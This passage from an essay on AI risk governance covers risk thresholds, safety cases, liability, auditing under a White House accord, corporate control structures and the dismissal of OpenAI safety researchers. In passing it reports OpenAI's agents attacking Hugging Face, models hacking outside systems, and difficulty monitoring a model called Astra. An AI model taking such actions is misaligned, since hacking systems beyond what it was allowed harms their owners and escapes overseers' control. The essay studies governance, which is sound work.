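If each round carries a 49% risk of losing everything and otherwise doubles the number of Earths, the expected number of Earths rises by 2% a round, while the chance of survival falls by almost half. Someone who maximises expected utility and values a second Earth as much as the first would accept a risk of up to 50% to double, so they would narrowly accept a single round. The same reasoning applies before every later round, so they would never stop. Someone who weights probabilities by r(p) = p² would value the first round at only 0.52 Earths and refuse it.

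FTX collapsed eight months after the interview came out. It had passed billions of dollars of customers' deposits to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, and in 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that he had talked of flipping a coin that would destroy the world if it landed tails, as long as heads would make the world more than twice as good. His answer to Cowen therefore seems to have been sincere, and it should have worried anyone trusting him with money.

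This is still only one case, and people picked it out after the collapse. Someone can accept the game in a philosophy seminar and still be scrupulous with other people's savings, and nothing in the interview showed that Bankman-Fried would deceive his customers. Such questions also become less useful once leaders know that a bold answer can harm them. An economics blog later quoted the exchange under the title *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), and a leader with something to hide could follow that advice.

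As with the 2026 pauses, a sacrifice is better evidence than words, but outsiders have to know how much the company gave up. In September 2026 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the company was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The delay may therefore have cost it little. A leader would reveal more by publishing, before a test, which result would make the company stop and for how long. Outsiders could then compare the promise with what the company did.

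### Limits set in numbers

Society could also set a limit itself, so that the decision would no longer depend on each leader's tolerance for risk. Nuclear regulators have done this for decades. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face. That limit was about 1 in 2 million a year. Engineers work to a target of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of serious damage to a reactor's core.

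Reactors have melted down more often than the American target allows. Power reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have had major meltdowns (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or one per 4,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough, since not all of these reactors had to meet the American target and a single tsunami caused three of the meltdowns. The risk calculations have been more useful for finding weaknesses than for predicting how often meltdowns happen. A 1975 study for the American regulator found that small leaks and operators' mistakes accounted for a large share of the risk, and both played a part at Three Mile Island four years later.

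AI has no such target. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and his colleagues proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a superhuman AI. They named it after Arthur Compton, whose reported limit for the risk of igniting the atmosphere was three in a million. In 2026 Gan proposed a ceiling of about 5% a month, but he chose it to study what regulation could achieve, not as an acceptable level of risk.

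Companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework calls for stronger safeguards when a model's abilities reach a "High" or "Critical" level, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar systems. Companies that sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to stating which risks they would accept, but they choose the criteria themselves. Capability thresholds are easier to test than a probability of catastrophe, and they can change what a company does. The chance that Astra would reach the "Critical" level was one reason for OpenAI's pause in August 2026. But two companies can agree that a model has reached a threshold and still disagree about whether a remaining 1% risk is too high.

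A numerical limit would settle that disagreement, but a company that wants to launch can meet any limit by dishonestly lowering its risk estimate, as NASA's managers could have done with their figure of 1 in 100,000. The nuclear figures also can't be copied directly, because the acceptable risk depends on the gain, and a society can get electricity from other sources more easily than it can get a cure for ageing.

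### Making developers argue that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to write it and a regulator or reviewer can reject it, so the burden of proof is on those who want to go ahead. Before the Challenger launch, NASA instead put that burden on the engineers who wanted to wait.

Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. It has had no platform disaster on that scale since. But companies also changed their equipment and training in those years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the safety cases.

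A written case can also give false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, but the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found it full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't.

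In 2024, Joshua Clymer and his colleagues described four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. A developer can argue that the system can't cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that a trustworthy AI adviser has judged it safe. The first argument stops working as models become more capable, and the others depend on research that isn't finished. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases. Safety cases are likely to help most when a reviewer independent of the developer looks for flaws, because the argument may be wrong in ways its writers can't see, as Ord and colleagues warned about collider reports.

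### Making companies pay

Liability is meant to correct a leader's incentives. Limited liability lets a company ignore harm it could never pay for, and compulsory insurance corrects this only up to the amount insurers can cover. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together provide roughly $16 billion for an accident, whereas the Fukushima disaster has cost well over $100 billion.

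In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way to hold AI companies liable for the risk of disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Courts could add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm and a 1 in 100 chance of a minor accident with the same cause. If the company had to pay an extra $100 billion after the minor accident, its expected extra payment would be $1 billion, equal to the expected harm from the disaster.

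Companies the size of OpenAI or Anthropic, which Basu describes as worth or hoping to be worth more than $1 trillion, might be able to pay $100 billion. But for extinction, with 8 billion lives valued at $10 million each, the same calculation gives a penalty of $800 trillion. Weil's method also works only if warning accidents happen well before the disaster and a court can tell how close each one came to it.

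There is some evidence that making employers pay for injuries prevents deaths. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in the late 1980s that deaths at work in the United States would rise by roughly a fifth to a third without compulsory insurance for injured workers. Insurers could set premiums for that insurance because workplace accidents are common, but they have little data on accidents with advanced AI. In late 2025, several large insurers asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Liability is therefore a promising remedy for cyberattacks and other harms that a company can survive, but it gives little protection against ruin.

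### Outside auditors and the White House accord

Limits and safety cases are only as good as the information behind them, most of which companies control. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

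- controls on what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, while Amodei called it only a start. In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

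It is too early to know whether the accord works, but an experiment in India shows what could go wrong. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that these auditors found 7% of plants over the legal limit for soot and dust, when the real share was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others check some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

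Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Paying auditors from a common fund and assigning them at random would remove that reason, although few organisations have the skills to audit frontier AI. Auditors under the accord assess whether a company's controls work, not whether the remaining danger is acceptable. Even a perfect audit would only improve the estimate of the risk, and someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

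Companies can give auditors real access when they want to. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in August 2026. In September, Altman promised independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees. But companies can also withdraw access, and the accord creates no legal duty to maintain it.

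### Who can overrule the people in charge

A leader who receives an honest warning may still face pressure from investors to ignore it. Anthropic has tried to reduce that pressure through its ownership structure. According to Fortune's account of the company's October 2026 filing to go public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing this control.

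The structure makes it easier for Anthropic to stop, since outside shareholders can't outvote the founders or replace most of the board. Anthropic announced its six-week training delay a month after the filing, so the prospect of new investors didn't prevent a short pause. Nobody has tested whether the company could accept a long pause. It would still need money for computing power, and investors can refuse to provide more even if they can't vote.

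Protecting the founders from shareholders also makes it harder for shareholders to correct the founders' mistakes. If the founders underestimate the danger, the trust is the main internal check, and its power has no end date but can be amended. The founders' control lapses only when fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. The structure doesn't address the unilateralist's curse, because even a careful Anthropic can't stop another developer from launching.

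OpenAI's history shows how weak a formal power to overrule can be. In November 2023 its non-profit board, which had no duty to make money for investors, dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The episode shows that a board needs the support of staff and funders to use its power, though it doesn't show that this board was right, because the board had given the public little explanation. Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem.

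### Dissent inside the company

Boards and auditors rely on employees to tell them where to look, which is why OpenAI's dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni attracted so much attention. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details.

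The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company's reason was her access to an executive's email. OpenAI had granted her that access for recruiting, she had asked the IT department to remove it, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni believes all three lost their jobs for putting safety before the company's short-term interests. All three also deny leaking a story to the press about how hard it was to monitor the Astra model.

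Outsiders can't tell who is right. Safety researchers can break rules like anyone else, and a company that couldn't protect its secrets would itself be dangerous, since some of those secrets would help attackers. The three researchers also have an interest in defending their conduct. But OpenAI holds most of the evidence that could settle the matter and has published none of it, so believing its account requires more trust than believing theirs, which at least includes specifics the company could rebut.

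Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from speaking up. Suppose five employees notice the same dangerous fault. If each has a 50% chance of speaking up, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. If fear cuts each person's chance to 10%, that falls to 41%. The arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, but here it is good that one person is enough to raise the alarm, because others can check whether it is false before anyone acts on it.

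Insiders' warnings also have to influence decisions. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If the report is correct, the company had the knowledge that makes insiders worth trusting, but its executives didn't use it. The argument for relying on informed insiders would then support giving safety staff more power, not leaving the choice to executives.

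The law offers limited help. California's 2025 frontier AI act protected certain employees who reported catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers, but it didn't cover conversations with a private evaluator such as METR. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would place little burden on the company and would protect its critics and its confidential information.
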